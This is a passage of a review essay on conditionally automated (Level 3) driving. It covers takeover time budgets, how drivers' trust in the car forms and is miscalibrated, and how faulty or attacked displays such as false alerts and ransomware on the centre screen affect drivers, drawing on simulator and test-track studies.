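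Simulators could make takeovers look either worse or better than they would be on the road. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel free to finish a sentence before looking up. They also know that a request is coming. In the nine-scenario experiment, they practised for ten minutes and never waited more than a minute for a request. An owner who gets one request a month has had much less practice and may be half asleep. The simulator also stood still, so participants could not feel the car brake or swerve.

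Comparisons made within a simulator, such as the finding that dense traffic makes takeovers rougher, are probably more reliable than the exact takeover times measured there. Researchers have also tested takeover requests on test tracks and real roads, but Wang and Zhou describe those studies as small and scripted. Such studies can show whether a typical driver copes, but they can't measure failures as rare as one driver in a thousand.

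### What a late request costs

The following calculation is illustrative. At 95 km/h, the top speed of Mercedes's Drive Pilot in Germany, a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This produces the long slow tail that experimenters observe. The share of drivers who need more than *t* seconds is then

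1 − Φ(ln(*t/m*)/σ),

where *m* is the median time, σ describes the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean and standard deviation of an experiment are enough to calculate both parameters, since σ² = ln(1 + SD²/mean²) and *m* = mean/√(1 + SD²/mean²). For the younger drivers who were reading, *m* is 3.2 s and σ is 0.47.

The table applies this to three groups from Liang and colleagues' review. The first two faced no imminent collision or had at least 15 seconds before one. The third had to respond within eight seconds or as fast as possible.

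| Drivers and situation | Mean (SD) | Need over 10 s | Need over 7 s | Need over 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, reading, low urgency | 3.61 s (1.79) | 0.8% | 5% | 33% |
| Older, reading, low urgency | 4.33 s (1.84) | 1.2% | 8% | 50% |
| All ages, watching video, high urgency | 1.97 s (0.95) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4% |

With the full ten seconds, about 8 in 1,000 of the younger readers would not have begun to act in time. If the request comes three seconds late, the number rises to about 50. If it comes six seconds late, the car is 106 metres from the obstacle and the number is about 325, or forty times the original. The number rises even though the drivers are no less capable, and it rises by the same amount whether a dirty camera is slow to pick out the cones or an attacker holds the request back.

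The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because drivers hurry when they can see that time is short. When Gold and colleagues gave drivers five seconds' warning instead of seven, the mean takeover time fell from 2.89 to 2.10 s. This made up for 0.8 of the two lost seconds, but drivers still had only 2.9 s left for the manoeuvre, compared with 4.1 s after the longer warning.

In other respects it is too optimistic, because it counts a driver as successful even if she only touches the brake in the last tenth of a second. Li and colleagues tested margins of three to six seconds between the first input and the obstacle, and found that drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below their limit. If the younger readers also need four seconds, about 9% of them run out of time even when the request comes on time.

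The tail is also extrapolated from modest samples. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, takeovers in non-critical situations took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. A log-normal curve with the younger readers' parameters would produce a time that long about once in 200,000 takeovers. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had little reason to rush, so their result doesn't refute the table, but real tails may well be heavier than the curve predicts. None of these percentages is a crash rate, since the car may slow down by itself while it waits for the driver.

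### Can any fixed time budget be safe?

A fixed time budget can be long enough for a specified share of drivers in specified conditions, but no single figure is safe for everyone. The UN's usual ten seconds gives nearly all the drivers who were reading in the example time to begin acting, but it is shorter than the longest measured times for understanding the traffic or driving steadily again.

Researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because of how they designed their experiments. Liang and colleagues list nine studies that compared several budgets. In six of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Researchers who compare four seconds with seven will probably recommend seven. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of up to 15 seconds and recommended 15. Seven seconds has become customary in experiments, although Gold and colleagues,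 whose work made it popular, noted that drivers still had poor situation awareness with that much time.

But more time is not always better. Wan and Wu tested time budgets of up to a minute and considered ten seconds acceptable, because safety improved little beyond that. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm if they can't yet see a reason for it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. The improvement is well supported, but the case for the decline rests largely on comfort and efficiency, and the review contains no measured curve. Preferences also differ, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

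Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed budget with an adaptive one, equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre. In her dissertation, Liang found that takeovers went best with a buffer of five to six seconds. But every driver had seven seconds in total, so the drivers with that buffer were those who had reacted in one to two seconds. The experiment therefore can't show that a slow driver would do better with more time, although that seems likely.

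The participants wanted more time. Drivers who took three seconds to act wanted a budget of about 8.7 s, and those who took six wanted about 11.3 s. An adaptive rule matched these preferences better than a flat seven-second budget, with a 13% smaller average error. But the rule used each driver's actual takeover time, which a car would have to predict.

The main obstacle is predicting how long each driver will take. Liang's best model explained only about 14% of the variation in individual takeover times, and almost all of that came from drivers' ratings of their spare capacity, which they gave after each takeover, too late for a car to use. A longer time budget also requires the car to recognise the problem sooner. It can do this for a motorway exit or mapped roadworks, and Liang limits her proposal to such planned situations. If a load has just fallen off a truck, the budget depends on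 how far away the sensors detect it, however slow the driver is.

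## How trust in the car is formed, misjudged and manipulated

A time budget helps only if the driver starts to act when the car issues a takeover request. Drivers with equally good attention and reflexes may behave differently because they trust the car to different degrees. One may look up, take hold of the wheel and wait because she still expects the car to handle the roadworks. Another may have switched the system off ten minutes earlier because she never trusted it.

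### Trust, reliance and calibration

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) uses John Lee and Katrina See's standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the driver does, such as leaving the system on, continuing to watch a film or waiting for the car to brake. Trust makes reliance more likely, but a tired driver may rely on a system she doubts, and a driver who trusts the system may still turn it off because she enjoys driving.

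Trust calibration is how closely a driver's trust in the car matches what the car can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the car's abilities, and undertrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the car's reliability, and good specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and situations rather than to the car as a whole.

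Specificity of trust matters at Level 3 because a driver watching a film relies on the car both to drive well and to recognise in time when it can't continue. She can judge its driving on every trip, but she learns about its warnings only when one comes. If the car misses a hazard and nothing happens, she learns nothing from it, because she was watching the film.

Ayoub and colleagues also describe how Hoff and Bashir divide trust by its origin. Dispositional trust comes from personality, age and culture, and changes little. Situational trust depends on the traffic, the task and the driver's current state. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience, so an advertisement, a friend's video and a month of uneventful commuting can all affect it.

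### Too much trust and too little

The clearest evidence of the dangers of overtrust at Level 3 comes from an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler. Forty people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulator after receiving information designed either to raise or to lower their trust in the car. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment for the finding that high trust leads to more collisions.

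The introductions produced medium-sized differences in reported trust. People in the high-trust group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at their non-driving task. When an obstacle forced a takeover, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would put all six crashes in the same group about once in 50 experiments.

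The drive also included two harmless situations in which taking over was optional. According to the published abstract, the high-trust group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the car in these situations, although one would expect distrustful drivers to intervene more. Either the abstract has the groups reversed, or trust affected optional takeovers differently from urgent ones.

Undertrust is also risky, though it looks less dangerous than overtrust because a driver who takes over needlessly is at least driving. A needless takeover carries the same risks as any other, and she may not have looked around first. If the car comes closer to a truck than she likes, for example, she may grab the wheel abruptly. If she never looks away from the road, she gets little benefit from Level 3 and may tire herself out. Stapel and colleagues found that monitoring automation can be more mentally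 demanding than driving.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, gave 20 people a simulated Level 3 car that could complete its whole urban route without an error, but didn't tell them so. Once the automation became available, participants could switch it on and off as they liked, and those who switched it off had no fault to correct. Two participants crashed into a vehicle or another object, presumably while driving themselves, since the automation made no errors. The crashes are weak evidence that undertrust is dangerous, because the automation was unavailable at the start and they may have happened before the drivers could switch it on.

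### How trust changes during a drive

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had earlier proposed a formal model of when drivers switch automation on and off. It tracks trust *T*, perceived risk *R* and mental workload *W*, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates them every second:

*T*(*k*+1) = *a*₁*T*(*k*) + *b*₁*d*(*k*) + *c*₁

*R*(*k*+1) = *a*₂*R*(*k*) + *b*₂*d*(*k*) + *c*₂

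*W*(*k*+1) = *a*₃*W*(*k*) + *b*₃*d*(*k*) + *c*₃

Here *k* counts seconds, and *d* is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The coefficient *a* sets how much of the previous value carries over, *b* is the effect of roadworks, and *c* is a steady drift. Reliance, *q*, is 1 when the automation is on and 0 when it is off:

*q*(*k*+1) = 1 if *T*(*k*+1) > θ₁ or *R*(*k*+1) < θ₂ or *W*(*k*+1) > θ₃, and 0 otherwise.

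Each driver has her own three thresholds θ and nine coefficients. Because the conditions are joined by "or", a driver who distrusts the car still leaves it on if she feels safe enough or is busy enough.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that for one driver *a* is 0.98, *b* is −0.006 and *c* is 0.014. Her trust settles at *c*/(1 − *a*) = 0.7 on a clear road and falls towards (*b* + *c*)/(1 − *a*) = 0.4 in roadworks. If her threshold is 0.55 and neither of the other conditions holds, she switches the automation off 35 seconds into the roadworks. If the roadworks last a minute, she switches it on again 17 seconds after they end. Ten seconds of roadworks, the length of the UN's usual minimum for a takeover, would lower her trust only to about 0.65, so in this model trust that has built up over a drive can't adjust within a time budget.

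Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to data from 16 people aged 19 to 31, 12 of them women. The participants rode through a simulated city with construction zones and rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident at certain junctions. Although the car counted as Level 3, the researchers told them to pay attention and always be ready to take control, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's job.

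For nine of the 16 participants, the model reproduced all three ratings with a typical error of no more than a tenth of the scale. For 13, it was right about whether the automation was on more than 80% of the time. But it could score this well without predicting any switches. For one participant, it never predicted a switch and was still right 90% of the time, because the automation stayed in the same setting for most of the drive. Trust crossed its threshold in nine of the fitted models, perceived risk in five and workload in one, and no threshold was crossed in four. Trust typically changed most slowly and perceived risk fastest.

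The model did less well at prediction. For the seven people it had described well, the researchers refitted it to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second. It was right about the automation more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only 36% and 41% of the time for two others, which is worse than chance. It met the earlier standard on all three ratings for only one person.

Their 2026 method estimates a range of possible values for each quantity and narrows it by observing whether the automation is on. The study had 20 participants, who may include the original 16, and 15 usable cases. For 11 of these, the estimated range was compatible with at least 75% of the later ratings. But each person gave only a handful of later ratings, and a wide range is more likely to be compatible with them by chance. One participant's estimates were compatible with all the later ratings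 but covered 38% of all possible values.

The method also predicted whether the automation would be on a minute later, with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.74 for predictions fifteen seconds ahead, which is closer to the timescale of a takeover request. The car drove without errors in both studies, so they show how trust changes when the road looks difficult, but not when the car fails.

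### First impressions against experience

Ayoub and colleagues did show people failures. Over three sessions, 42 university students watched videos, each about 26 seconds long, of a car described to them as Level 3. Every session began with ten videos. For some students the car always succeeded in these, to produce overtrust, and for the others it always failed, to produce undertrust. In the next twenty videos the car failed once, four times or six times, making it 95%, 80% or 70% accurate.

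Each video paused before showing what the car would do, and the students said whether they would take over. They could change their answer after seeing the outcome. After each of the last 20 videos, they also rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

Students quickly adjusted their ratings to the car's performance. In the 70% sessions, those who had seen ten failures raised their average rating from 1.6 to 3.3 after one more video, and those who had seen ten successes lowered theirs from 5.5 to 4.3. Over the 20 videos, accuracy had a large effect on the ratings, but the opening videos had no significant effect.

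The students' choices showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy had no significant effect on how often their first answer matched what the car then did or on how often they changed that answer. But students whose opening videos showed failures matched the car less often and changed their answers more. In Lee and See's terms, reported trust had good resolution but the choices did not.

This suggests that a first impression can keep affecting what people do after they have revised what they say. The evidence is limited because the students watched videos over Zoom, with no car to control and nothing at stake. The matching score also depends on skill at predicting failures as well as trust. A student who foresaw a failure and chose to take over counted as agreeing with the car, and fog or snow was a useful clue because the failures happened in bad weather. The score did not differ between the two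 groups during the opening videos, when the manipulation should have been strongest.

Takeover requests also change trust. Ayoub and colleagues describe work by Hergeth and colleagues in which trust fell sharply after the first request, then rose up to the eighth. Drivers may at first see a request as a failure, and later as a sign that the car can detect its own limits. Schwarz and colleagues found that people who had no requests on their first drive did not lower their trust when requests came on the second. An owner whose car has never issued a request may therefore be slow to accept that it sometimes needs a driver to take over.

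### Watching the hazard and still crashing

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments in Sweden that used a real car and a physical obstacle. The 106 drivers were Volvo employees who didn't develop automation. Each supervised an automated car for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with a safety driver in the back. The car ahead then swerved to reveal a balloon car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds away. The drivers had a Level 2 duty to watch the road, and the car issued no takeover request.

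| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief request to supervise | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered |
| 16 | Written guide to the car's limits and the driver's duty | Eyes on the road | 5 hit the bag |
| 30 | Classroom training on the limits | Eyes on the road | 7 hit the object |
| 30 | Classroom training on the limits | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 9 hit the object |

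With only brief instructions and no reminders, more than a third of drivers looked away for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely prevented this. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves (28%) crashed into it while looking at it. Keeping their hands on the wheel made no significant difference to when drivers steered.

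The written guide didn't prevent a similar lapse earlier, halfway through the drive, when the car drifted into the next lane and six of the 16 drivers left it there until it steered back by itself. One driver who later hit the bag explained, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. For these drivers, 30 minutes of smooth driving had more influence than classroom training about a week before.

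The setting may have exaggerated the problem. Some drivers said that hitting the object in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and they might have been less willing to wait if it had been a real stationary car. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do.

At Level 3, a takeover request would signal to the driver that driving is now her task. This should remove much of the misunderstanding, but perhaps not all of it, because the car keeps driving while the request is active. A driver who looks up and feels the car steering smoothly could conclude that it is handling the situation.

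In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found less of this passivity when a simulated car suggested an action, such as avoiding a collision, and asked participants to decide what to do. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants who had more than 3.5 seconds took account of how accurate the car was. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car suggested. The drivers on the test track had about three seconds after the object came into full view, but nobody had asked them to decide. Trust may therefore do most harm when drivers don't realise they have a decision to make.

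### Names, marketing and uneventful miles

Marketing can distort a driver's trust in a car without anyone hacking it. In 2020, Liza Dixon introduced the term "autonowashing" for marketing that makes driver assistance seem more autonomous than it is. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites the argument that the names of Tesla's Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, have misled drivers about what the cars can do.

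That argument is plausible, but their own interviews can't test it, because all 17 participants used the same product under the same name. A proper test would compare how people use the same system under different names. Körber's experiment comes close, since it changed only what people heard about the car. Its result also suggests what a malicious person could achieve with misleading videos or instructions, without altering the car's software.

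Mukherjee and colleagues' interviews are more informative about how trust grows with use. Between March and July 2024, they interviewed Tesla owners and users in the United States and Canada who had used Full Self-Driving for at least six months. Most used it for at least 90% of their driving. The team recruited them through social media and personal contacts, so they were probably more enthusiastic than the average owner.

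Participants became more comfortable with the car when it did something they couldn't have done. One recalled a storm in which "you could barely see out the front windshield" but the car drove perfectly. The same person believed the car had saved them by swerving away from a driver who ran a red light. Participants found long drives less tiring, but they also paid less attention. One had fallen asleep on a motorway, and another said "you could zone out". A third felt nervous about driving manually again.

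Researchers use the term "complacency" for a loss of vigilance towards a system that usually works. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver admitted sometimes forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies, mostly from outside driving, in which more automation improved routine performance but left people less able to cope when it failed.

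A driver in a Level 3 car can stop watching the road without being complacent, because the car is meant to be used that way. She becomes complacent if she falls asleep, climbs into the back, or assumes she can finish a chapter after the car has asked her to take over.

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a car misses a serious hazard without warning once in 500 trips, a rate of 0.2%. An owner who makes 200 trips has a 67% chance of never experiencing this. Yet 200 trips without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5% per trip. Even an owner who trusted the car exactly as far as her experience justified would have almost no evidence about the kind of failure most likely to kill her.

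Some of Mukherjee's participants did see rare errors, which made them careful. One had been through certain junctions about a hundred times. The car drove the same way 98 times, then did something else "out of the blue", and this driver never fully trusted it. Software updates also disrupted what people had learned about the car, and one participant described having to rebuild trust after each update. Even an update that improves the car can make a driver's trust less accurate if she still expects it to behave like the old version.

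Few of the 17 drivers had learned the system's limits from Tesla. One said that there was no instruction booklet, and ten named YouTube as a source of information. Online communities warned them about known problems, such as sudden braking for no reason, but people who post videos choose what to show for their own purposes.

Drivers can also misplace their trust by confusing one level of automation with another. Mukherjee and colleagues quote the American road safety regulator's guidance that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver. Mercedes customers could confuse the two when they move from a Level 3 car to one with the company's new hands-free Level 2 systems. The new car may drive faster and on more roads, which could make it seem more autonomous, but its driver must watch the road again. No study has yet measured whether such drivers keep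 the habit of looking away.

### Does reported trust predict behaviour?

After the encounter with the obstacle, Pipkorn and colleagues had each of the 76 test-track drivers rate how far they had trusted the car to handle it. The researchers classed 46 drivers as high-trust, 26 as low-trust and four as in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

Low-trust drivers steered a median of 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Both groups first showed surprise at about the same time, more than seven seconds before reaching the object, so high-trust drivers noticed that something was wrong as early as the others but waited longer to act.

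The rating is much less useful for identifying dangerous drivers than this suggests. More than half of the high-trust drivers (25 of 46) avoided the object. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, but with so small a group, that result is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 11%. A bigger weakness is that drivers were asked about their trust after the encounter. A driver who has just hit a bag while waiting for the car to steer is likely to say that she trusted it, whatever she would have said five minutes earlier.

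Körber's experiment avoids this problem because the introductions came before the drive. It is therefore better evidence that trust can cause late takeovers, but it compares groups, so it doesn't show that a person's trust rating predicts what they will do. Ayoub's study gives reason to doubt that it does, because the students' ratings and choices responded to different things.

Part of the difficulty may be that the same trust rating means different things for different people. Jeevanandam and Jain imagine one driver with a trust of 0.9 who would switch the automation off only if it fell below 0.3, and another with a trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. The smaller the gap between trust and threshold, the closer the driver is to taking over. A carmaker could estimate this gap only by observing the driver for a while. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest giving the more trusting driver an earlier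 takeover request, but their participants never received one, so it is not yet known whether this would help.

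## False, missing and excessive messages to the driver

A driver who has stopped watching the road learns about the car's condition from its displays, sounds, vibrations and sometimes spoken messages. These messages depend on their own hardware and software, so they can be wrong when the car is driving correctly, or seem normal when it isn't. An ordinary fault can cause this. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) cites an American recall of Tesla cars in which a screen failure sometimes prevented the turn signals from coming on in automated mode. An attacker could produce similar effects.

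### Missing and false takeover requests

If the driver watching the film is approaching roadworks and the takeover request never reaches her, she has no reason to look up, because she also hears nothing when everything is fine. People seldom notice a missing signal unless they expect it at a particular moment.

The outcome depends on where the failure lies. If the car has issued the request but an attacker has disabled the screen, speakers and vibration, the automated driving system still detects that the driver hasn't responded. Under the UN rules it can begin a minimal risk manoeuvre after ten seconds, so the braking is her first warning. She might then grab the wheel without knowing why the car is slowing. If the car never detected the roadworks, it neither issues a request nor stops, and she keeps watching her film until it reaches the cones. A late request is less serious than none,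 but each second of delay leaves more of the slower drivers unready to take over.

In *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, Ban and Jeon describe a Level 3 simulator experiment by Louw and colleagues in which the automation stopped giving feedback without requesting a takeover. The first time this happened, drivers looked mainly at the instrument panel and were slow to look back at the road. They improved with repetition, but a car owner may experience such a failure only once.

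Drivers tend to obey an urgent signal before checking the reason for it, so a driver who receives a false request to take over may do so at once, without checking for a van in the next lane. Ignoring the request isn't reliably safe either. If only the display is wrong, nothing happens, and she learns that she can disregard requests. But if the automated driving system itself issued the request by mistake, the car will slow down and may stop in its lane on a clear motorway.

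Ban and Jeon also summarise a Level 2 simulator experiment by F. Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacks included false emergency sirens, altered dashboard warnings and unintended lane changes. Drivers who saw and heard explicit warnings looked more often at the screen and the road, and braked sooner. Those who faced silent manipulation tended to keep looking at their other task and reacted late or not at all. An attacker sending a false warning would be relying on the same quick reaction that makes a genuine warning useful.

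### Displays that hide a fault

A falsely reassuring display can mislead drivers who habitually check the instruments instead of the road. In the study by Cai and colleagues, a status tablet held drivers' attention. If a similar tablet shows that all is well, a driver may glance at it and return to her film, missing a fault she could have seen through the windscreen.

Researchers at Coventry University tested a mild version of this in a Level 3 simulator with 37 drivers. Each driver made three 12-minute trips and worked on a paper word-search puzzle once the car was driving itself on the motorway. On one trip, the turn signals failed during an overtake and did not show on the centre screen or the instrument panel. On another, ransomware appeared on the centre screen. The third trip had no failure. The car drove properly throughout and never requested a takeover, but drivers could take control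 at any time.

In *The notorious B.I.T* (2023), a study of eye movements, most drivers didn't notice the missing turn signals. Six took over after this silent failure, and none took over on the trip without a failure. If the fault had made no difference, all six takeovers would fall on the same trip by chance only about once in 32 experiments. Yet only one of the six reported noticing the fault. Some drivers may have sensed something odd without being able to say what, or forgotten it by the time the researchers asked.

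This is good evidence that busy drivers miss small display faults. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a screen that shows a clear lane while the car drifts towards a barrier, because a missing turn signal mainly affects other road users and the driver could not have noticed it from the car's movement.

### Ransomware on the centre screen

The ransomware in the Coventry experiment was much harder to miss. It addressed each driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect the personal data they had entered earlier. It also covered the part of the screen that showed whether the car was driving itself. Drivers could restore the normal display by tapping a button to pay after the trip.

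Nine drivers took over after the ransomware appeared and six after the silent failure, which was not a significant difference. The difference was clearer in how many drivers had gone back to the puzzle within a minute, which was 32 after the silent failure but only 24 after the ransomware.

One driver crashed about four seconds after seeing the message and taking over. Nine takeovers are too few to show how dangerous such messages are, because with one crash the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly half. But the crash illustrates a cognitive attack, because the automation was working and the driver would probably not have taken over without the message.

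Payre and colleagues also found that steering varied about three times as much for drivers who took over as for those who left the automation driving. They interpret this as poorer control. However, people normally steer less smoothly than a simulated automated car, so it would be fairer to compare the drivers who took over with their own ordinary driving.

Nearly half of the drivers looked at the ransomware for more than 12 seconds. At its typical speed of 61 mph (98 km/h), the car would travel about 330 metres in that time. A Level 3 driver may look away for that long anyway, and reading a ransom note is no worse in itself than doing a puzzle. Looking at the ransomware becomes dangerous if the driver has already taken over, or if the ransomware covers a genuine takeover request on the screen.

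The drivers' written comments suggest why so few intervened. In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) report that some drivers couldn't tell whether the attack affected the screen or the automated driving system. One driver worried that the system might "conflict with me taking back control". Others took the message for spam, and one called it "the carmaker's problem, not mine". Several said they hadn't taken it seriously because they were in a simulator, so drivers on a real motorway might react more strongly.

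Most of the drivers let the car continue. This was the right decision, since the driving system was intact, but they had no reliable way of knowing that. The screen could have looked the same if the attacker had also reached the steering.

### Too many alerts

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop heeding alerts after too many have been false. Suppose a driver gets one genuine takeover request a month, and a faulty sensor or an attacker adds a false one every week. Fewer than one in five of the requests she gets are then genuine.

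She should still respond to all of them. Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine, *H* the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and *C* the harm from obeying a false one. Responding is the better choice whenever

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If *H* is 100 times *C*, this holds as long as at least about one request in 100 is genuine. But she learns something different from experience, because each false request interrupts her film, while she may never have been harmed by ignoring a real one. Even if she still responds to requests, she may start looking for the reason for each one before she puts down her tablet, which uses up part of the time budget.

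In *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, Lanigan (2025) discusses such judgements using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell real threats from false ones from the amount of evidence she needs before acting. False requests could make a driver need more evidence before she acts without making her any worse at recognising roadworks. The Coventry experiment couldn't test this theoretical prediction because drivers met only one failure per trip. Frequent requests are not necessarily harmful, since Hergeth and colleagues found that trust fell at first but recovered over repeated requests.

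Lanigan tested how drivers react when too many alerts arrive at once. Fifty people, 19 of them professional heavy-vehicle drivers, drove a 12-tonne truck on real roads in Colorado. The truck had no automation, and the drivers believed the study was about driving styles. About halfway through the trip, the speedometer and engine-speed needles fell to zero, every warning light came on and a beep sounded twice a second. The brakes, steering and engine worked normally. The attack ended after a minute, or sooner if the driver stopped.

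| What drivers heard beforehand | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Average time to release the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an attack | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 30.3 s |
| An attack was possible | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 16.1 s |
| An attack was possible, and how to respond | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 7.5 s |

Ten of the 11 ordinary drivers who knew nothing about an attack kept going for the full minute. Lanigan had expected most drivers to stop, whatever they had heard, because the alerts were so alarming. The alerts made it obvious that something was wrong but gave no instructions on what to do.

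The instructions were to check the surroundings, slow down and pull over. They appear to have worked very well, but drivers received them shortly before setting off, so we can't tell from this study whether drivers would remember the instructions a year later. Lanigan also filled the uninformed group first and randomly assigned people only to the other two. The average times count anyone who never fully released the accelerator as taking 60 seconds. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant.

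Stopping was a cautious response, since the truck still worked. But if every driver learned to pull over whenever the instruments behaved erratically, an attacker could stop vehicles just by corrupting their displays. A Level 3 driver would also be less ready to respond than these truck drivers, who already had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

Ban and Jeon examined how non-driving tasks affect responses to an attack, using a Level 4 simulator and 45 drivers with an average age of 25. Drivers doing one or two of these tasks were less aware of the road and responded more slowly than those doing none. Safety-related attacks also increased mental workload, so an alert can add to the demands on a driver when she needs spare mental capacity.

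Drivers who recognise an attack don't always respond to it. In a Level 3 simulator study by Aliebrahimi and Miller, which Ban and Jeon summarise, drivers who knew more about cybersecurity took over faster, but some drivers recognised the attack and did nothing. In another Level 3 study, by Wang and colleagues (2024), some drivers ignored or misunderstood live warnings about an attack. Training beforehand led to more timely braking.

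### Trust after an attack

The effects of an attack can outlast the false message. Lim and colleagues studied this in a Level 3 simulator. Trust fell sharply and recovered only partly, even after the car had gone back to driving without errors, according to the summary by Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*. An owner might therefore stay wary after the carmaker has fixed the problem.

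The evidence from Coventry is less clear. In *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) report that trust fell after both failures, especially the ransomware. They suggest that some scores were low enough to indicate active distrust. But when Payre and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in 2023, they found no significant difference in situational trust between the three trips, or in general trust between the start and end of the study. Drivers who took over did report less trust than those who didn't. Since they gave these ratings after the trip, low trust may have led them to take over, or a stressful takeover may have lowered their trust.

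Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in a simulated Level 4 or 5 robotaxi, reported in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*. Fifty people sat in the front passenger seat. Each took a normal ride, one on which the car changed its route without notice, and one on which ransomware locked the passenger tablet and demanded payment to continue. They then rated the service from 1 to 5.

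| Average rating | Normal ride | Unannounced route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

The route change alone accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in trust, and trust did not differ significantly between the two attacks. Most of the Coventry drivers missed their silent failure, but the passengers here probably noticed the route change because they had a trip display in front of them and no puzzle to solve. Alam and colleagues relied on questionnaires, and their participants were mostly young and highly educated. The passengers also couldn't take over, so the results may not predict what a Level 3 driver would do.

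A carmaker's response to a cyberattack can affect how much trust it loses. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed 163 people in the UK an online animation of a Level 5 car whose dashboard malfunctioned, then told them the cause was a cyberattack. Participants then read about either a good or a poor response by the company. Average trust in the car fell from 80 out of 100 before the journey to 34 at the end. Trust in the company ended at about 48 after a good response and 18 after a poor one.

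The company's response also affected trust in other self-driving cars, which averaged about 47 after a good response and 35 after a poor one. Participants' trust in self-driving cars had averaged 37 at the outset, roughly the same as after the poor response, so a poor response didn't necessarily damage the reputation of the whole industry.

### Lost trust as an attacker's aim

An attacker could harm a carmaker without causing a crash by putting a message on thousands of screens, because owners can't easily tell whether the attack affects the driving system. In Alam and colleagues' robotaxi experiment, simulated ransomware reduced people's willingness to use the service from the middle of the scale to roughly "disagree", although the attack was on the tablet.

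The effect of these attacks on trust could make the carmaker a better target for extortion than the driver. The Coventry drivers had little intention of paying £200, but a carmaker might pay much more to stop owners from abandoning a feature. A competitor or a hostile government could want to discredit the technology without asking for money. These motives are inferred from the effect on trust, and the experiments don't show that any real attacker has had them.

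An attacker could also reduce a driver's trust so that her own reaction causes the harm. A driver who no longer believes takeover requests may dismiss a genuine one, which could help a second attack succeed, or she may switch off the automation and drive home tired.

A driver is right, however, to stop trusting a driving system that an attacker has reached. The attack succeeds when she abandons an uncompromised driving system because of a compromised screen, or keeps relying on a compromised one because its screen looks normal. Reassuring drivers after an attack could therefore be dangerous unless the carmaker knows which parts of the car the attacker reached.

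### What conversational assistants add

A conversational AI assistant can ask questions, give reasons and answer a driver's doubts, whereas a warning light has a fixed meaning. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) analyses a proposed design with two AI agents. One talks to the driver and remembers her preferences. The other uses those preferences to propose actions such as changing lanes, and fixed rules check each proposal against physical and legal limits.

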